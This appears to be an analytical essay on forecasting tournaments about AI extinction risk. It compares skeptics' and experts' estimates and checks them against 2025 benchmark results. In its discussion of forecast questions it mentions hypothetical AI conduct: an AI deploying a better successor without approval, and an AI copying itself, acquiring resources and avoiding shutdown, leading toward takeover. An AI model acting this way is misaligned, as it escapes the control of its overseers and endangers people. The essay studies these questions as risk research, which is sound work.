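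The skeptics expected slow change in more than AI capability. One of them, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. He thought it would take a long time to develop such advanced AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time again for it to kill everyone. Only the first of those delays is about how fast AI improves. Blake's estimates also depended heavily on the deadline. On another forecasting platform, Blake put extinction by 2200 at 4%, compared with 0.20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 in the study, though the 4% may include other causes. Despite the skeptics' general belief in slow change, their median forecast gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100.

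Starting assumptions could lower a person's risk estimate by making rapid AI growth seem unlikely. If that is their only effect, skeptics and concerned participants should give similar estimates once both suppose that rapid growth happens. The gap should remain if the assumptions also make people expect slow deployment, effective resistance and many survivors. Blake's answers to the ARC Evals question suggest that it would remain, because a positive finding would raise Blake's estimate only from 0.20% to 0.22%. However, AI could have the abilities in question without being able to improve itself, so a positive finding would not necessarily mean rapid growth.

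## Forecasts of near-term AI progress and how they fared

In the 2022 tournament (XPT), AI experts gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. If beliefs about rapid progress explain that gap, the experts should also have expected AI to advance much faster. They did expect faster progress, but on most questions the two groups were much closer than on extinction. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the near term than about its risks.

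### What the two groups expected

The tournament included several questions about advanced AI. One was about a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions well across many expert fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. A third was whether annual world output would ever exceed its previous record by more than 15%.

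*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the answers to these questions and to a survey that most participants filled in after the tournament. The table shows median forecasts of progress alongside median forecasts of extinction.

| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
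| The four-skill system exists | 2046 | 2060 | 14 years |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% | 9-fold |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 46% | 20.5% | 2.2-fold |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 87% | 74.8% | 1.2-fold |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 20% | 13% | 1.5-fold |
| A year of 15% growth by 2100 (tournament) | 25% | 2.75% | 9.1-fold |
| A year of 15% growth by 2100 (survey) | 5% | 3% | 1.7-fold |
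| A year of 15% growth by 2070 (survey) | 15% | 3.8% | 3.9-fold |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9-fold |

If extinction requires AGI and the superforecasters considered AGI as dangerous as the experts did, the superforecasters' lower chance of AGI by 2100 would reduce the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk to 2.6%. Using the 2050 AGI forecasts instead, which reflect more of the disagreement about timing, would reduce it to 1.3%. Both figures are still several times the superforecasters' own estimate of 0.38%.

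The ninefold gap for 2030 seems to support the critics more, but it could explain the extinction gap only if nearly all the danger came from AGI arriving this decade. The experts do not seem to have thought so. Hadshar reports that their median probability of AI extinction by 2050 was 1.1%, so they placed almost two-thirds of this century's risk after 2050.

Beliefs about economic growth could explain much more of the extinction gap. The 9.1-fold growth gap in the tournament would be enough to account for all of it, but only five AI experts answered that question. When 23 AI experts answered it in the survey, their median was 5%, and the growth gap nearly disappeared. The same 23 experts gave such growth a 15% chance by 2070, which is inconsistent with a 5% chance by 2100, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. On a logarithmic scale, belief in explosive growth could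 account for anything from a quarter of the extinction gap to all of it, and the experts' answers are too few and too inconsistent to narrow that range.

The superforecasters' answers also depended on how the question was asked. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, had built a model of when people could afford enough computing power to train an AI system as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. With the superforecasters' median forecasts of computing prices and spending, the model gives about a 35% chance of this by 2070. When asked directly about the chance of 15% economic growth by 2070, the superforecasters said 3.8%. They may have doubted that computing power would lead to such growth, or rejected Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power the system would need.

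A group outside the tournament fits the critics' view better. Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave it 1%. A reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 Samotsvety forecasters had also put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. These forecasters expected AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did and were much more worried. But the two groups nearly agreed about AGI by 2100, which Samotsvety put at 81% and the superforecasters at 75%. Their questions defined AGI and the bad outcome differently, so the exact size of the gaps means little.

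### How the teams argued about general AI

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He found this easy to understand, since anyone who followed the field through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with success always about 30 years away. He was asking them to believe that AI had suddenly become underhyped, and in 2022 he had little evidence for this that he could put into words.

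McCluskey had the most success with a participant who thought it was a mystery how an AI system could understand causes and effects. He referred the participant to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had other doubts of the same kind that never came up. Skeptics also recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted.

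The teams' written summaries, which Hadshar quotes, contain much the same dispute. Participants who expected AGI soon pointed to new language models and to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that bigger models and more data would be enough without further theoretical breakthroughs. Others thought AI still needed such breakthroughs or would lack training data for most of what people do. Some expected a late date for more mundane reasons, such as the possibility that nobody would bother to teach an advanced system *Montezuma's Revenge*. One team recorded the worry that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI."

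McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become. This is one participant's impression, and a big impact need not mean extinction.

He would have preferred to discuss how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, and when unaligned AI would become dangerous, but the organizers spread the debate over 59 questions. As a result, participants seem to have spent more time on whether general AI was coming than on how fast it would then improve.

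### Evidence about individuals

The most direct test of the critics' claim would be to correlate each participant's forecast of progress with their forecast of extinction. Hadshar's account of the timeline forecasts compares group medians. Neither it nor the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports this correlation, but the institute has released the raw data, so anyone could calculate it.

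Group medians cannot show whether people who expect advanced AI sooner also give higher estimates of extinction risk. Suppose three experts expect advanced AI in 2035, 2046 and 2070, and estimate the risk at 10%, 3% and 1% respectively. Earlier dates then go with higher risk. If the first and last experts swapped risk estimates, earlier dates would go with lower risk, but the medians would still be 2046 and 3%.

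In the tournament, nine AI experts gave a date for the four-skill system and 29 gave a forecast of extinction, so the medians did not come from the same set of people.

Even a correlation would need careful interpretation, because fear of extinction can lead people to forecast later dates for advanced AI. One team justified its latest dates partly by saying that humanity had a more than 5% chance of dying out first.

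McCluskey reports one comparison that groups participants by their concern about AI instead of by profession. When asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost in 2030, participants who were concerned about AI gave a median of $156 million, and skeptics gave a median of $100 million. McCluskey thought this was the most promising disagreement likely to resolve this decade, but a gap of about 1.6-fold is a small difference in near-term expectations.

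Discussion may have narrowed that gap. On the same question, AI experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament. McCluskey, who forecast $12 billion for 2030, suspected mild peer pressure, since superforecasters usually made up more than half of the people answering any question. The change probably made the experts' forecast less accurate, because by 2023 McCluskey had already seen an estimate that Anthropic might spend as much as $150 million on its next model.

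Karger and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the tournament. Participants who most strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

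However, a sincere belief in faster growth could produce the same pattern. If one person expects AI capability to grow by 50% a year and another expects 60%, their forecasts will differ by only about 20% after three years, but by a factor of about 150 after 78 years, the time from the tournament to 2100. The finding is therefore evidence that worried participants did not expect unusually fast progress in the next few years, but they might still have expected much faster progress later in the century.

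### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament questions. Three were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. A fourth was about the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, about five years before the experts' median date and ten years before the superforecasters'. The institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened.

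| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the ratios for the four results gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' expectations. The evidence is probably much weaker than that, because the results are far from independent. Better language models could raise every score at once. The evidence still clearly favors the experts on how fast AI would improve between 2022 and 2025.

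Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a later survey of forecasts made about one year ahead instead of three. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and the experts on its LEAP panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected in mid-2025.

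### Whether accurate forecasters saw more risk

The experts were not more accurate overall, despite their advantage on AI. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and clean energy, but of the two fields, their forecasts were more accurate only in AI.

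Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone might therefore have scored well mainly by expecting little change, which would be weak evidence that they can judge a technology that changed quickly.

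The institute divided participants into four groups by the accuracy of their forecasts and compared the groups' median estimates of long-term risk. It found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were near zero, and none was statistically significant.

If all 169 participants were included, a measured correlation of zero between accuracy and risk estimates would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.15, which excludes a strong relationship. For the 29 AI experts who forecast extinction risk, the interval would be about −0.37 to 0.37, so that group is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, so a correlation based only on the AI questions would better test whether the people who foresaw fast progress also feared extinction.

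Participants who did well on another measure of skill, predicting what other participants would say, did give lower risk estimates. The tournament rewarded these predictions on questions about dates after 2030. According to Hadshar, the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure, 16 people, gave a median 0.088% chance of AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that group had only five people.

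People who are good at predicting others' answers may also have good judgment about the world, and some evidence suggests this is true for short-range questions. But the superforecasters' advantage over experts came from being better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may already have known one another's views. The superforecasters had also given the AI results of 2025 an average probability of only 9.7%.

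### What the surprise implies about risk

The superforecasters' errors are evidence against their expectations about the speed of AI progress, but they are evidence against the low risk estimates only to the extent that those estimates depended on speed. The hypothetical skeptics Ben and Cleo both started with an overall extinction risk of 2.9%. If the 2025 results persuaded each of them to raise their chance of rapid growth by 25 percentage points, Ben's estimate would rise to 7.4%, because he thought rapid growth was unlikely but dangerous. Cleo's would rise to only about 3.4%, because Cleo thought people would probably survive rapid growth.

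In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports that this rose to 1% in the survey, when they supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Going by these medians, superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still see only half as much risk as the experts already did. Supposing AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, but widens the gap from 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

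The superforecasters and experts are closer when they suppose a year of 15% growth by 2070. The superforecasters' median is again 1%, but the experts' is only 3%, so about half of the original disagreement disappears on a logarithmic scale. This is the tournament's best evidence for the critics, although a threefold gap remains.

The comparison is less reliable because the survey question was about the probability of human extinction and didn't specify AI as the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%, so some of their apparent rise may come from nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. If so, the assumption of AGI changed their view of AI even less than the figures suggest, and they were more like Cleo.

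Survey participants also estimated the probability of extinction by 2200, still supposing AGI by 2070. With the later deadline, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Other threats could again explain some of the increase, but it suggests that the superforecasters expected much of the danger from AGI to take more than 30 years to develop.

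## Risk estimates if AI begins to improve itself

People surveyed after the 2022 tournament were asked to suppose that AGI or explosive economic growth had arrived, neither of which is the same as AI improving itself. Rosenberg and colleagues came closer to the critics' claim in the 2023 collaboration, when they asked participants in one quick question to suppose that an AI system had started writing better AI systems. Two other quick questions concerned sudden gains in efficiency and skill at programming, and one in-depth question concerned explosive growth.

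The table gives the median answers, where "risk" means the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Skeptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes AI (by 2030) | 10% | 30% | 20.71% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Fast AI efficiency gains (by 2030) | 15% | 32% | 23.06% | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
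| AI coding (by 2030) | 65% | 25% | 16% | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Transformative growth (by 2070) | 43% | 26% | 19.75% | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

### An AI that writes better AI

"AI writes AI" means that an AI system, on its own initiative, creates a program that is better at building AI and then uses it without anyone's approval. Of the 18 people who answered, 17 said they would be more worried if this happened, and one said their level of worry wouldn't change.

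On the critics' view, the worried group should think the event more likely. It does, by 10% to 2%.

The two groups' risk estimates remain far apart when both suppose that AI has begun to improve itself. If their disagreement followed beliefs about rapid AI capability growth, these estimates should be similar. The concerned group's median is 30% and the skeptics' is 0.21%, a ratio of about 143. If AI doesn't begin to improve itself, the ratio is about 207. Supposing that it does therefore brings the groups slightly closer in relative terms, but widens the gap from about 21 to 30 percentage points.

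Ruling out the event by 2030 would lower the concerned group's implied risk estimate by less than one percentage point, from about 21.6% to 20.7%. If the group's high estimates depended on expecting the event, they should fall sharply. The 21.6% is the average of the group's risk estimates if the event happens (30%) and if it doesn't (20.71%), weighted by the event's 10% chance of happening. It is lower than the group's initial median of 25%, partly because only eight of the group's 11 members answered this question.

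So the medians look much closer to the invented example of Dora and Evan, who disagree about the risk whether or not AI improves itself, than to that of Ada and Ben.

### Exchanging beliefs about self-improvement

Swapping the two groups' probabilities for the event, 10% and 2%, is another way to see how much they matter. Each group keeps its own estimates of the danger.

For the concerned group, using the skeptics' 2%:

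2% × 30% + 98% × 20.71% = 20.9%

For the skeptics, using the concerned group's 10%:

10% × 0.21% + 90% × 0.10% = 0.11%

The concerned group's estimate falls from 21.6% to 20.9%, and the skeptics' estimate rises from about 0.10% to 0.11%. If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's 10% probability for the event, the ratio between the groups' overall estimates would fall from 212 to 195, which would remove about 1.5% of the disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Even if the skeptics became certain that the event would happen and the concerned group became certain that it wouldn't, the concerned group's estimate would still be almost 100 times as high as the skeptics'.

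The same calculation for all four events gives these overall risks:

| Event | Concerned, own chance | Concerned, skeptics' chance | Skeptics, own chance | Skeptics, concerned group's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes AI | 21.6% | 20.9% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Fast AI efficiency gains | 24.4% | 23.2% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| AI coding | 21.9% | 22.3% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Transformative growth | 22.4% | 19.9% | 0.11% | 0.27% |

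The skeptics' low starting point did not force them to answer this way. A skeptic who gives the event a 2% chance could put the risk at up to 5% if it happened, because 2% of 5% is 0.10%. The median skeptic put it at 0.21%, far below that limit. An estimate of 5% would have been within a factor of six of the concerned group's.

A skeptic whose overall risk estimate was 0.10% could have agreed with the concerned group's 30% only by giving AI self-improvement a 0.33% chance or less. That would have matched the critics' account, in which skeptics accept that self-improvement would be deadly but aren't worried because they are nearly sure it won't happen.

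Some skeptics did answer roughly that way about a different event. Kim put the overall risk at 0.02%, but would raise it to 5% if evaluators such as ARC Evals found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Kim gave that finding a 0.1% chance, and wrote that "an AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing." Gus, another skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5% after the same finding. The median skeptic would go to 1%, almost five times the figure for "AI writes AI." The concerned group ranked the two events the other way, at 25% after the escape finding and 30% after "AI writes AI." The skeptics seem more worried by AI that people can't switch off than by AI that improves itself. However, they spent about an hour on the escape question and ten minutes on the self-improvement question, which may explain some of the difference.

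If AI begins to improve itself, the skeptics' median risk estimate roughly doubles, while the concerned group's rises by less than half. But the skeptics' estimate starts so low that it would still have to double about seven more times to reach 30%.

Rosenberg and colleagues similarly swapped the two groups' probabilities to see how much each group might expect the other to learn. When the skeptics' probabilities are replaced with the concerned group's, the skeptics' median value of information from "AI writes AI" rises about ninefold. That is still only about a quarter of 1% of the value of knowing the outcome for certain, for someone who puts the risk at 0.10%.

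### Pascal and Ash

Medians can combine answers that no single person gave, so it helps to look at two individual participants. Rosenberg and colleagues give the full answers of Pascal, in the concerned group, and Ash, a skeptic. Each had their group's median value of information for "AI writes AI."

| | Overall risk | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 9% | 75% | 10% | 6% |
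| Ash | 0.1% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.0978% |

Pascal put the probability of AI self-improvement by 2030 at 75%, compared with the group's median of 10%. Using Ash's probability of 10% would lower Pascal's risk estimate from 9% to 6.4%. Pascal's stronger belief in self-improvement therefore accounts for nearly a third of that estimate, which supports the critics much more than the medians do. But 6.4% is still about 64 times Ash's risk estimate, and using Pascal's 75% would raise Ash's estimate only to about 0.11%.

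The answer to this question should remove 21.7% of the disagreement between Pascal and Ash, compared with 1.58% for the median pair. Most of that reduction comes from the possibility that the event doesn't happen. That would surprise Pascal, whose estimate would drop to 6%, while Ash's would hardly change. If the event does happen, the gap between their estimates grows from 8.9 to nearly 9.9 percentage points.

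The Forecasting Research Institute published a data file with each participant's estimates of the overall risk, the chance of each event, and the risk if that event happens, so anyone can repeat the exchange for every pair.

### Whether self-improvement would be fast

The critics can reasonably reply that they attribute high estimates to *rapid* self-improvement, and "AI writes AI" doesn't specify a speed. A skeptic could suppose that an AI system has written a slightly better one and still expect decades of slow progress.

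At least one skeptic, Xander, argued along these lines in a forum debate with Kim about runaway growth. He said developers could run millions of copies of GPT-4 for what it had cost to train, which he had seen estimated at about $40 million. He added that human-level AI researchers wouldn't stay at that level for long, because they would start improving the techniques used to build them.

Dean, a skeptic, was 90% confident that OpenAI couldn't constantly run millions of copies of an AI system, and guessed that doing so would require more than a tenth of all the data center chips sold in the previous year. He thought manufacturers probably couldn't increase chip production even fivefold, and that even with better designs for chip-making machines, someone would still have to build the machines and the factories. Dean accepted that a superintelligent system might invent technologies that removed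 these delays. But a human-level system wouldn't have those technologies yet, so he expected the step from human-level to superintelligent AI to take years rather than months.

If many skeptics shared this view, their low risk estimates for "AI writes AI" could reflect doubt about how fast AI would improve after all. They might agree with the concerned group about the risk from an intelligence explosion but not think that this event would start one.

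The question about efficiency gains is useful here because it does specify speed. The question was whether, at least once by 2030, the computing power needed for the best performance on the most common benchmark in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Xander described efficiency as improving about tenfold every two years, and at that pace a hundredfold gain would take about four years. Rosenberg and colleagues say that both groups tended to see such a rapid gain as a sign that AI could improve itself, since people seemed very unlikely to achieve it without AI.

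The skeptics' median risk estimate after such a leap is 0.30%, three times their usual estimate. The concerned group's is 32%, so the ratio between the groups is about 107, roughly half the present ratio. On a logarithmic scale, the assumption of a leap removes about 14% of the disagreement, twice as much as the assumption that "AI writes AI." Speed therefore seems to matter, but most of the disagreement remains.

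If the two groups swap beliefs about how likely the leap is, their risk estimates change much less. The concerned group's estimate falls by 1.2 percentage points and the skeptics' rises to 0.13%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the concerned group's median probability of the leap as 15% in one place and 16.5% in another. Using 16.5% makes the fall 1.3 points and leaves the skeptics' estimate at 0.13%.

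They also say that nearly all participants agreed the leap would be a bad sign, but by their own count, seven of the eight concerned participants who answered would be more worried, compared with only five of the nine skeptics. The other four skeptics wouldn't change their estimates at all. Those four may have had a sensible reason, because a hundredfold saving on one benchmark could come from a specialized trick that did little for AI in general, whether a person or a machine found it.

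### Skill at programming

"AI coding" asked whether AI would be able to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. Writing software is a large part of building AI, so someone who expects AI to improve itself should probably expect it to gain this ability first.

The skeptics gave AI a 70% chance of beginning to improve itself, slightly higher than the concerned group's 65%. Doubt about AI's ability to program therefore can't explain the skeptics' low risk estimates. They didn't think self-improvement would change the risk of extinction, and their median estimate was 0.12% whether it happened or not.

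The concerned group's median would fall to 16% if AI could not do this by 2030, a bigger fall than for either of the questions closer to self-improvement. This is probably because they expected AI to succeed, so they would take failure as a sign that progress was slower than they had thought. Part of their worry depends on continued progress in fairly ordinary abilities, but the skeptics also expected this progress, so it can't be the source of the disagreement. Only five concerned participants answered, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the median a good deal.

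### What the answers about self-improvement leave open

The "AI writes AI" question requires both self-improvement and disobedience. If a company told its best model to design the next one and then approved the result, the answer would be "no," however much better the new model was. The answer could remain "no" even if AI research became almost fully automatic under human supervision.

The concerned group's 10% is therefore a poor measure of how likely its members thought self-improvement was, because some may have thought it very likely to happen with permission. The 20.71% they gave if the event doesn't happen has the same problem, because it covers futures with a lot of supervised self-improvement.

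The wording makes the median skeptic's low estimate, 0.21%, more striking, though. An AI system that deploys its successor without permission has both improved AI and escaped some human control, which should worry people more than supervised self-improvement would.

Participants may have imagined different events. Alex Lawsen pointed out to the researchers that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the description, while a worried person pictures an alarming one. For "AI writes AI," the harmless case might be a programming assistant that rewrites part of its own code and installs the update, which makes it run slightly better.

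Different interpretations of the event probably explain part of the gap, but only an extreme difference could explain all of it. Suppose the skeptics agreed with the concerned group that a serious case would mean a 30% risk, and kept their usual 0.10% for a trivial one. To arrive at 0.21%, they would have to think that only about one such event in 270 would be serious. That seems too few, given that the description requires a better AI system and unauthorized deployment.

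The 2030 deadline is a bigger problem for the critics' opponents, because self-improvement could still start later. Suppose a concerned participant thinks that self-improvement brings a 30% risk whenever it happens and that there is no risk without it. If it hasn't happened by 2030, a 69% chance that it will happen later would keep their estimate at 20.7%. Their worry would depend entirely on self-improvement, but their answers would match the group's medians. The small fall from 21.6% to 20.7% is therefore very weak evidence that the concerned group has other reasons to worry.

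The concerned group may stay worried after a "no" because AI could still begin to improve itself at a later date. That doesn't explain why the skeptics stay so calm after a "yes," so it doesn't support the idea that the two sides would agree if AI improved itself. The question asked both groups to suppose that this had already happened, with seventy years left for a catastrophe to follow.

All three were ten-minute forecasts, so figures such as 20.71% look more accurate than they are. Even if the median skeptic had said 1% instead of 0.21%, the concerned group's estimate would have been thirty times as high.

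### Explosive economic growth

The last of the four questions was whether transformative growth would occur by 2070. As in the tournament, this meant world output passing its previous record by more than 15% in a year, so a rebound from a recession would count only if it passed the old record by that much. All 22 participants gave an in-depth forecast.

This question divided the groups more than almost any other. The concerned group's estimates of the chance of rapid AI capability growth ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%. The skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%, so the two ranges did not overlap.

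Across all participants, estimates of the chance of transformative growth and of the risk of existential catastrophe had a correlation of 0.72. This supports the critics less strongly than it appears to, because the institute had chosen two groups with very different risk estimates, and anything else on which the groups differed would also correlate highly with those estimates. The correlation doesn't imply that, among worried people, those who expect more growth are more worried.

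Swapping beliefs also supports the critics more here than on the other questions. If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's 43% probability of growth, their median risk would rise from 0.11% to 0.27%. If both groups used 43%, the ratio between their risk estimates would fall from about 208 to 83, removing about 17% of the disagreement on a logarithmic scale. If growth actually happened, the ratio would be 52.

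Participants disagreed about whether growth would be good or bad, but that calculation assumes they divide into two sides according to whether they expect it to be dangerous.

| | Would raise risk estimate | Would lower it | Would not change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Skeptics | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Explosive growth would make Vincent, in the concerned group, more worried. He suspected that economically useful AI and AI capable of destroying the world have a lot in common, so such growth would show that very powerful systems existed. He also thought that new systems take a long time to introduce, so growth could stay gradual even as AI became very dangerous.

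Pascal thought that if AI caused a catastrophe, it would probably first produce 15% annual growth and then, one to ten years later, annual growth of over 100%. It would probably become able to cause the catastrophe one to ten years after that.

Pascal's reason was about the share of its resources AI would need to exterminate people. Flint, a skeptic, had argued that AI would do this only if it thought the result was worth an enormous, persistent effort. Pascal asked whether it would matter if AI needed less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint said it would. Claire, another skeptic, thought that people leave most ants alone but might get rid of them if it took that small a share of their resources. Pascal then guessed how much economic growth this would take. Thirty years at 15% would make the world economy about 66 times larger, which he thought probably wouldn't be enough without radical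 new technology. Thirty years at 30% would make it about 2,600 times larger, and he thought it fairly likely that this could be enough. The question requires only one year of 15% growth, which would be a small step toward either total.

Stella, also in the concerned group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Vincent. The question's detailed rules exclude anything produced by AI outside human control. Transformative growth would therefore mean that people had built extremely powerful AI and managed to control it. For a catastrophe to follow, Stella reasoned, their control methods would have to fail on some later system, and the earlier systems would have to be unable to help. Stella thought this was possible but contrived.

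Xander, who had argued in the forum that runaway growth was possible, would also find a year of such growth reassuring. He would take it to mean that AGI, and almost certainly superintelligence, had arrived and had not killed everyone within that year. He would lower his risk estimate from his usual 35% to about 25%.

Among the skeptics, Ash's estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean's would fall from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no clear connection between capability growth and extinction risk, because he thought extinction would come from badly misaligned AI and didn't see why growth would make that more or less likely.

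Vincent's and Stella's answers show how much the group median hides.

| | Chance of growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |

Stella thinks explosive growth is more likely than Vincent does, but is much less worried about extinction. If both adopted the skeptics' 2% chance of explosive growth and kept their other answers, Vincent's overall estimate of extinction risk would fall from 30% to about 15%, while Stella's would rise from 10% to about 19%. Their estimates would be much closer because they disagree mostly about how explosive growth would affect the risk.

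Stella probably wouldn't become more worried if someone convinced her that AI would never be powerful enough to cause such growth. The calculation keeps her 19.8% fixed, but that figure covers both futures in which AI is too weak to transform the economy and futures in which it escapes control or kills everyone before the economy has time to grow. Evidence that AI would stay weak should lower her 19.8% as well as her 52%. The exchange calculation has this problem for every event in the collaboration, but it matters less for most of them because the two risk estimates are closer together.

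Vincent wrote that a catastrophe was somewhat more likely after transformative growth, "but not dramatically so," yet his answers make it more than four times as likely (60% versus 13.9%). The researchers calculated the 13.9% from his other answers, so he may not have noticed what his 60% implied.

The rule about control makes transformative growth a poor stand-in for rapid AI capability growth. An intelligence explosion that ended in an AI takeover might produce factories and power stations extremely quickly, but their output would not count. Someone certain of an intelligence explosion could still give this question a low probability because they expected people to lose control before the economy could benefit.

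For the median pair, learning whether transformative growth happens should therefore widen the disagreement by 5.3%. If AI's effect on GDP stayed as small until 2070 as Todd found it in 2026, Vincent would have reason to worry less, and Stella, by her own figures, would have reason to worry more.

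## The time between powerful AI and AI dominance

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration barely raised their risk estimates when they supposed that AI had begun to improve itself by 2030. The critics could explain this if the skeptics expected AI to take centuries after that to threaten humanity. Two of the collaboration's long-range forecasts suggest that many skeptics did expect this, so these forecasts are the study's best evidence that the groups disagree about speed.

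Both groups thought powerful AI would very likely be developed by 2100, with median forecasts of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains. They would count it as developed once more than 60% of a standing panel of US economists agreed that it existed.

Participants also gave the year, if any, by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. To meet this definition, AI had to be at least as powerful relative to humans as humans were relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never," which suggests they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen.

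The concerned group's median date for AI dominance was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The 405 years between these dates don't measure how long either group expected dominance to take after powerful AI arrived. Participants didn't say when before 2100 they expected powerful AI, but the medians set rough limits on that interval. If powerful AI arrives by 2100 and dominance comes in 2450, the skeptics' interval is at least 350 years. If AI must be powerful before it can dominate, the concerned group's interval is at most 22 years, from 2023 to 2045.

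### Why the skeptics expect a long interval

Rosenberg and colleagues studied the skeptics' written reasons and interviewed three of them. One reason was that people might still be needed for important tasks after AI had passed the 95% mark. The skeptics compared this to self-driving cars, where a "long tail" of difficult cases has slowed progress. If AI surpassed people at everything except commanding soldiers and repairing power stations, it might count as powerful AI even though people still held most of the power.

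The skeptics also expected AI's physical abilities to lag behind its mental ones. They cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is often easier to build a machine that reasons abstractly than one with the physical skills of a small child. They argued that AI would need such skills to gain control of resources in the physical world.

A forecast about robots complicates this. Participants estimated the chance that by the start of 2030 an AI system could assemble an intricate scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Flint, whose value of information for this question was the median among the skeptics, gave it 75%. Yael, the median in the concerned group, gave it 33%. Yael would raise her risk estimate from 17.5% to 21% if it happened, but Flint would stay at 1.1% either way. He may have thought that one skilled robot was still far from widespread use of robots, since he wrote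 elsewhere that AI would first need "major physical penetration in our lives."

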